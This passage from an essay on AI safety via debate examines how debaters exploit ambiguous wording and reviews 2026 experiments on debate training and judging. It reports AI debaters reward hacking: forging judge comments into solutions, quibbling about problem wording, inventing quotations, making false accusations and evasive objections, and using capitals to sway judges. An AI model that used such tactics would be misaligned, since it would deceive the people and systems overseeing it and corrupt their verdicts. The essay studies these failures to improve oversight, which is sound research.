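A debate isn't a good way to test it, though, because the judge has to hear one case first. A judge convinced by the case for Alaska may then deny that the case for Bali could ever have worked. Evaluating the strongest case for each destination separately would be better. That is difficult with one person, who can't forget the first case before hearing the second. If the judge were a language model, its operators could show each case to a fresh copy.

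Another proposal is to have a third AI system forecast which destination the judge will choose, depending on which case they hear first. Someone hides the forecast from the judge, runs the debate and records the result. After many debates, they can see how good the forecasts are. Good forecasts are calibrated, meaning that choices forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time. They also have to vary between debates, because a system that always answers 50% may be well calibrated but still useless.

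Some invented forecasts show what the traveller could learn:

| Chance of choosing Alaska if its case comes first | Chance of choosing Alaska if Bali's case comes first | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | The order hardly matters |
| 80% | 25% | Whoever speaks first will probably win |
| 51% | 49% | The order hardly matters, but the result is close to a coin toss |

The forecast in the middle row is a good reason not to trust a verdict from a single debate. But even the top row doesn't show that the traveller should go to Alaska, because a good advertisement for Alaska may just be easier to write. Even if the forecast can show what will persuade the traveller, they still have to decide whether they want to be persuaded that way.

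### Asking somebody neutral what the question means

Barnes and Christiano had a neutral person, the "question-definer", explain the wording of their physics puzzles without seeing the debate. This person could read other puzzles from the same set to learn what kinds of simplification were normal, but couldn't see the answer to the one under debate. They were supposed to know no more physics than the judge.

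These restrictions make sense because the question-definer can't easily tell which side a ruling will help without having seen the debate, and can't choose the reading that makes the expected answer correct without knowing that answer. The limit on physics knowledge probably stops the debaters from using the question-definer as an extra expert.

The method suits puzzles because their author has fairly consistent habits. If the other puzzles ignore the slight support that air gives to a floating object, this one probably does too. A traveller's question doesn't come from a set of similar questions with known answers, but the traveller can act as their own question-definer and state before the debate that they want somewhere warm and quiet. The debaters can then work on whatever the traveller hasn't decided.

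For the strange animal, a question-definer could rule that "cat" refers to an animal's genes, and Alice would win. Someone else might have ruled the other way, but at least neither debater would have made the choice. The debaters could still influence the ruling through the questions they ask. Alice might ask whether an animal's species depends on its ancestry, while Bob asks whether people who want a cat want something that barks. The question-definer could reasonably answer yes to Alice and no to Bob and, being outside the debate, wouldn't see that each side now had a ruling in its favour.

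A language model acting as question-definer might also give a firm ruling when it should say that the question leaves the matter open. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes work by Shira Gur-Arieh and coauthors on "ambiguity collapse", where language models reduce a term with several meanings to just one. The researchers worry that models will replace useful openness with "decisive, singular resolutions".

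### Borderline cases

Vague words cause a different problem, because debaters can agree on the reading and still disagree. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines one person who says that the basketball player Michael Jordan is tall and another who says he isn't. The first means tall for an academic, and the second means tall for a basketball player. Asking them what they meant ends the argument. But if both mean tall for an academic, they may still disagree about an academic who is 181 cm, and asking what they meant won't settle it.

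"Clear flaw" works the same way. Suppose 12% of the students in study 14 dropped out before the final exam. Both debaters accept that number and use "methodological flaw" to mean a fault in how researchers ran the study, but only one calls the dropout rate a clear flaw. Cross-examination can establish what a debater means by "flaw", but not how many students must drop out before the flaw is clear.

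The honest debater could ask saved copies of the opponent for a cut-off. If ten copies all answer 10%, the opponent is committed to that number, though this doesn't make 10% a better choice than 15%. Asking for a cut-off can also hurt an honest debater who never had an exact number in mind, because its copies might answer 10%, 12% and 15%. This would look like dishonesty to a judge looking for contradictions, even though the debater was only using an ordinary vague word.

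The researcher could set a cut-off in the review plan, or a question-definer could choose one, preferably before anyone knows which side it will help. When the judge compares answers, the debaters can also avoid the word and describe the dropouts instead.

### Barring the disputed word

Chalmers offers a way to find out whether people disagree about anything except words. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some term means. To test for this:

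1. Bar the term, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one and isn't itself just about words.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was at least partly about something real. If there isn't, it was probably just verbal.

As a rough guide, the new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question. In the argument over whether Pluto is a planet, Chalmers thinks it may be hard to find such a disagreement once people stop using the word "planet".

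The same thing happens with the strange animal. Without "cat", "dog", "feline" or "canine", Alice and Bob can still describe the animal's genes, face and bark, and they agree about all of them. The judge can then ask what depends on the answer. If the judge asked because cats make them sneeze, the useful question is whether this animal will too. Alice and Bob may disagree about that, and evidence could show who is right.

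The iceberg debate is different because the two sides would still disagree about whether the tub will overflow if the judge barred the word "displacement". A debater caught using that word in two senses would therefore be wrong to say that the disagreement was only about a word.

For study 14, the judge would bar "clear", "flaw" and words such as "serious". The debaters might turn out to disagree about who dropped out. Perhaps one thinks caffeine made the weaker students leave, and the other thinks students left for unrelated reasons. This is a factual dispute, which they can debate in the next round. If they agree about who left, why, and how much it could have changed the result, they are only disagreeing about what to call it.

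The researcher still has to decide whether to include the study, because the plan excludes studies with clear flaws. Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter, as in laws, contracts and promises, where somebody has to settle what a term covers before anyone knows what to do. The plan is a little like a contract, and so is a lease that forbids dogs when the tenant owns the strange animal. The debaters could reasonably argue about whether excluding studies with a 12% dropout rate makes reviews more accurate. Chalmers wouldn't count that question as part of the original dispute if it mattered only as a reason for using "clear" in a certain way.

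### Where the test runs out

Chalmers presents this as a rule of thumb, not a definition or a mechanical procedure. Somebody has to recognise whether the remaining disagreement is itself about words. If they aren't sure, they can bar more terms and try again. Many disputes are partly verbal, so finding one factual disagreement doesn't mean the rest of the argument is factual.

Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on what the two sides already agree about. Two copies of the same model may agree on every fact about study 14. The judge may know almost none of those facts and would need to learn them before deciding anything.

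The test was also meant for people who want to find out what they disagree about, but debaters want to win. If Bob is losing, he might deny the results of the genetic test to make the dispute look factual. This is less of a worry than it sounds, because he would be giving Alice a definite false claim to attack.

A more serious limit is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If "good" were a language's only moral word, people who stopped using it might be unable to state a moral disagreement they still had. He thinks this is rare in a language like English and happens only with very basic concepts. But the holiday question may come close. Without "should" and "best", the debaters can still argue about whether the traveller would sleep well, make friends or want to go back. If they agree on all these predictions and still disagree about where the traveller should go, the test doesn't show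 whether they are arguing about a word or about what makes a holiday worth choosing. The same could easily happen with questions about what a good future with advanced AI would look like.

Verbal disputes are also hard to score. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, writes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response would be to declare it over. Philosophers can do that, but a debate used for training has to end with a score. If both sides got half the points whenever a dispute turned out to be verbal, a debater who expected to lose would try to make every dispute look verbal, just as Alice had a reason to call the holiday question unclear.

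One remedy would be to let the opponent answer such a claim by stating a disagreement without the barred word. If the judge agreed that this disagreement was part of the original dispute, the debate would continue on that point, and its winner would win the debate. A debater who was wrong about the overflowing tub would gain nothing by blaming the word "displacement". In the case of the strange animal, neither side could state a remaining disagreement, so they would have to split the points.

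## Do language models exploit unclear wording when they debate?

In 2026, Google DeepMind trained a language model to criticise solutions to maths problems, and it learned to quibble about the problems' wording. It might object that a problem didn't say whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. These objections won some of the judge's votes but rarely a majority.

Of the recent experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing a trained model exploiting ambiguity. But the critic attacked the wording of the question and didn't change the meaning of its own claims, so this isn't an example of the iceberg trick.

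In earlier debates, models often argued assigned sides of reading comprehension questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters made judges more accurate, after a previous attempt had shown no significant gain.

### A critic that learned to quibble

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind experiment. Reward hacking means learning to fool whatever scores your work, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model does the scoring. The team used competition-style maths problems with known answers but kept those answers out of the training, so only the judge's opinion determined the reward, as it would for a question nobody could check.

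In the main version, Alice writes a full solution and Bob gets one reply of at most 50, 100 or 150 words. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout training. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob gets the rest.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by adding fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. Nearly every solution contained some by 60% of the way through training. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while with Bob it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

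Bob developed two main kinds of criticism. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing, and he questioned the wording of the problem. For example, a problem might ask how many numbers satisfy *x*³ = 8. The expected answer is one, but the equation has three solutions if complex numbers count, so Bob can say that Alice answered the wrong question.

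One of Bob's two prompts told him to confirm correct solutions and ignore minor issues. Early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did, whichever prompt he had. The scoring probably explains this. If Alice is right and a quibble wins Bob one vote in eight, he scores 0.125, while agreeing with her would probably score almost nothing. Training can therefore encourage quibbles even if they hardly ever win the debate.

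Bob needed a word limit because without one he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a shorter account also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that even with the limit he used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution. They don't mind if Bob lies, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer in the deployed system. But they worry that the limit may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. The 150-word limit is still over three times what OpenAI's debaters had for a complete argument, and would leave some room to explain that a word had changed its meaning.

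Explaining a flaw may not be enough to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but made slow progress when the reward depended on convincing the judge. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy. Honest debaters at OpenAI had a similar problem when they understood a shift in meaning but couldn't show the judge why it mattered.

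### A weaker judge believed false claims about the question

The standard judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so it could often ignore an argument about wording and check whether Alice's answer was right. Judges in a real safety debate won't be able to check the answer themselves.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Its response suggests that disputes about what a question means work better when the judge can't work out the answer, though the team didn't report how many such claims Bob made or how often they succeeded.

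With the weakened judge, letting Alice reply in a third turn made her solutions more accurate than in two-turn debates, and nearly as accurate as in two-turn debates with the standard judge. But Alice also began using capitals and accusing Bob in her replies, so the improvement didn't come from a calmer discussion.

Kenton and colleagues mention concurrent work on easier maths problems in which solutions improved, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticisms. According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, the critics in that project also saved their best criticism for the last turn. A debater could likewise save a complaint about ambiguity until the opponent can no longer explain what they meant.

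A commenter on that post, who has also run some AI debate experiments, raises a different problem, judges' biases. In competitive debating, people misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" or speak very quickly because judges reward it. The commenter says something similar seems to happen in AI debates. Such a phrase can persuade a judge just by sounding like a reason, even if it has only one meaning.

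### What the sample debates contain

The DeepMind paper includes five sample transcripts, three with a critic. In one, Bob misses a real ambiguity. The problem asks for every *x* that makes three logarithmic expressions consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. Alice answers 64 and 1/4. With *x* = 1/4, the terms are −2, 0 and 0, which form a geometric sequence only if the fixed number can be zero, and textbooks differ on whether it can.

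Bob accused Alice of contradicting herself about a different case, in which the first term is zero, when he could have argued that 64 was the only answer. The judge correctly rejected the accusation. While checking Alice's work, it also chose a definition that allows zeros, which matched the expected answer. The result depended on that definition, which neither debater had argued for.

In another transcript, Bob was clearly evasive. Alice had solved an equation correctly, and Bob asked the judge to look carefully at how she had calculated a derivative. He called this step crucial but never said what was wrong with it, so Alice had no claim to refute. One of Bob's prompts tells him to point to the part of the solution that most needs attention if he can't find a mistake. In this debate Alice got to reply, and she explained the calculation again and won, even with the weakened judge.

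A third transcript, from training without a critic, shows how easily the judge could lose track of a claim. A boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumes that letter 9 arrives next and that the secretary types it first, which leaves 128 possibilities, one for each combination of letters 1 to 7 that might still be in the pile.

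But we aren't told when letter 9 arrives. The secretary may have typed it before lunch or may type it at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, that gives *k* + 2 possibilities instead of one. The average value of *k* is 3.5, so the total is 128 × 5.5 = 704.

The judge accepted Alice's answer without questioning her assumption. It also misreported her argument, saying that the secretary typed letter 9 last when Alice had said first. It then called her reasoning sound. A judge that misreports a single short solution may well miss a word that changes meaning between rounds.

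### Judges that repeat the critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether critics help judges without any training of the debaters. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model decides whether it agrees and explains why, and a weaker model from the same family judges the solution. The baseline is consultancy, which has no critic.

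In June 2026, the team added competition maths and reported the results in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The scores below average the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
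| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.535 | 0.690 | 0.709 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.682 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 |

When the team gave correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, debate had a statistically significant advantage in accuracy in five of the eight rows: both logic rows, the first two maths rows and the first code row. Debate helped mainly by giving the judge a concrete reason to reject a wrong solution, such as a difficult test case or an inconsistency in a grid.

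According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. Some weaker judges just summarised the criticism, and stronger judges often followed the critic too. In one Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, how often it reached the right verdict) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that difference may be because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems.

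A judge like this would be bad at settling arguments about meaning. It might agree with a critic who correctly said that "displacement" had changed meaning, but it might also agree with a critic who said so falsely. To tell a correct accusation from a false one, the judge would have to compare the two uses of the word for itself.

Rebuttals made little difference in these debates, at least for the more capable models. A debater who shifts meanings does it in a rebuttal, so a shift would hardly have affected the verdict either, and we can't tell from the scores whether the judge would have caught one. The debaters also had little reason to shift meanings, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and nobody trained either to win. A commenter called the format "a scaffolded grader" and said that safety research needs to test debaters who are really opposed. Elasky and colleagues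 plan to train debaters, and they aren't sure that their results will carry over to less clear-cut tasks.

### Choosing the most persuasive of many arguments

Training debaters is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute in 2026. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and, for longer debates, 20 replies to each criticism. A judge scored the resulting debates. The team could then calculate what would happen if each side submitted the most successful of several attempts.

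The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its private reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered yes or no. The 28 questions covered programming, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. A further reply from the proposer helped on programming and grid puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs.

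Choosing the most persuasive of ten criticisms instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with preliminary results from Kenton and colleagues, who found that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Training may explain the difference, because over many steps Alice can learn to beat a critic that never changes. Picking the best of ten attempts also favours only tricks the model already uses sometimes. If Sonnet never shifts the meaning of a word in 50 attempts, we can't tell from this method whether training would teach it to.

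The published examples show another limit. In one, a solution used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network. A successful critic tested the formula on a star with a centre and two neighbours, said that the correct answer was 4, and pointed out that the formula gave 6. The judge then put the probability that the solution was right at zero.

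The solution was wrong, as the critic said, but the critic also made a mistake. It takes one step to reach the first neighbour, one to return and an average of three more to reach the second, which makes five. The team still counted this as a good criticism because it led the judge to reject a bad solution. A critic who won by misinterpreting a word would get the same credit whenever the solution was wrong.

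The critics were sometimes evasive too. In another example, the most successful critic attacked a program's search method but couldn't find an input that broke it. It worked through a case that it said would fail, admitted that the program got it right, and then claimed, without giving an example, that the program could fail on a larger one. The prompt had forbidden the critic to concede, so this shows what a model does when it has to object and has nothing definite to say, but not whether it would choose to be evasive.

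### Subclaims that drift

Those debates didn't use recursion, where a piece of an argument loses its context. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate, which is recursive, about long reading passages. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, decided whether the final subclaims were true.

The debaters barely learned. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained near or below zero. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next one wasn't directly related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the whole passage.

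Guan and Hou attribute the provers' changes of subject between rounds to incoherent reasoning, though changing the subject looks a little like changing what a claim means. These provers hadn't learned to win. Guan and Hou didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. Their debates were shallow, and they trained the estimator to match the stronger models' verdicts, whereas in the theory its score is the opposite of the prover's.

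The labelling method could hide ambiguity. It checked each final subclaim several times and took a majority vote. If the checks disagreed because the subclaim had two readings, the vote would still label it true or false. An estimator that noticed both readings and answered 50% would lose points.

### Misleading people in detective stories

Deliberately adding manipulation to a debate makes it easier to separate two of the four remaining complications in testing, untrained debaters and the lack of human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Language models argued over which of two suspects was guilty, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement.

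The four ways of rewriting a speech were to keep returning to an early impression, make it longer than necessary, use technical language that added no information, or include a logical fallacy. Across all four, people's verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

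Liu and colleagues didn't include equivocation among the seven fallacies they used. The closest was the straw man, where a debater attacks a distorted version of what the opponent said. Barnes and colleagues had seen dishonest debaters do this by pretending to misunderstand a criticism. But Liu and colleagues estimate a single effect, 7.1 points, for all seven fallacies, so readers can't tell whether the straw man worked.

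The study also gave the opponent no chance to respond to the rewritten argument. The team rewrote one side and kept the other side's speeches from the original debate, so the opponent was answering an argument the judge never saw and couldn't point out the fallacy in the one the judge did see. The results therefore show what people miss without help, and an opponent who can point out the fallacy might reduce the effect. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

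The size of the effect also depends on selection. The team kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way, so an unselected rewrite would probably have a smaller effect.

### Would these experiments have caught a shift in meaning?

Debaters can exploit unclear wording even when a question has a definite answer. In OpenAI's physics puzzles, the tub either overflows or it doesn't, but debaters could still exploit the word "displacement" because they argued about it in ordinary language. A definite answer is useful in such a test because it shows which side was wrong.

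Most of the 2026 tasks leave less room for ambiguous wording than the physics puzzles. A competition maths solution consists largely of equations, and a critic can test a program on a particular input. A dispute over whether a formula gives 5 or 6 doesn't depend on the meaning of a word like "displacement". The reading passages and detective stories leave more room for ambiguity, but Guan and Hou's debaters were too weak to exploit it, and Liu and colleagues chose the manipulations themselves.

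The order of turns also limits how debaters can exploit ambiguity. In DeepMind's two-turn debates, Alice writes her whole solution before Bob attacks it, and she never replies. She can use a word in two senses within the solution, but she can't choose its meaning in response to his attack. Even when debaters get a reply, the judge in the DeepMind study has to rule on Alice's original final answer, so she could reinterpret a step in her argument but couldn't change her answer from 128 to 704.

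The researchers mostly scored whether the solution was correct and whether the judge recognised this. Those scores would not distinguish a successful shift in meaning from other causes of a wrong verdict, such as bluffs, arithmetic slips and capital letters. The transcripts contain only Alice's reply to the attack Bob actually made, and none of the published protocols involves asking a saved copy of her what she meant.

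The protocols also reveal little about whether a model would ask for clarification, because Bob had to object without first asking Alice what she meant. The scoring also gave him no reason to interpret ambiguous wording in her favour. His quibbles show that a model can find some unclear wording when that helps it win, but the geometric sequence case shows that it can also miss an ambiguity that would have given it a much better argument.

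Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to try debate next on tasks without definite answers, perhaps using a stronger language model as a stand-in for the truth. This would work if the stronger model is better at answering the same question. But if a question has two reasonable readings, the stronger model has to choose one or decline to choose, and any reading it chooses determines which answer is scored as correct. A debater that learned to predict this choice would score well, even if the person asking had meant something else.
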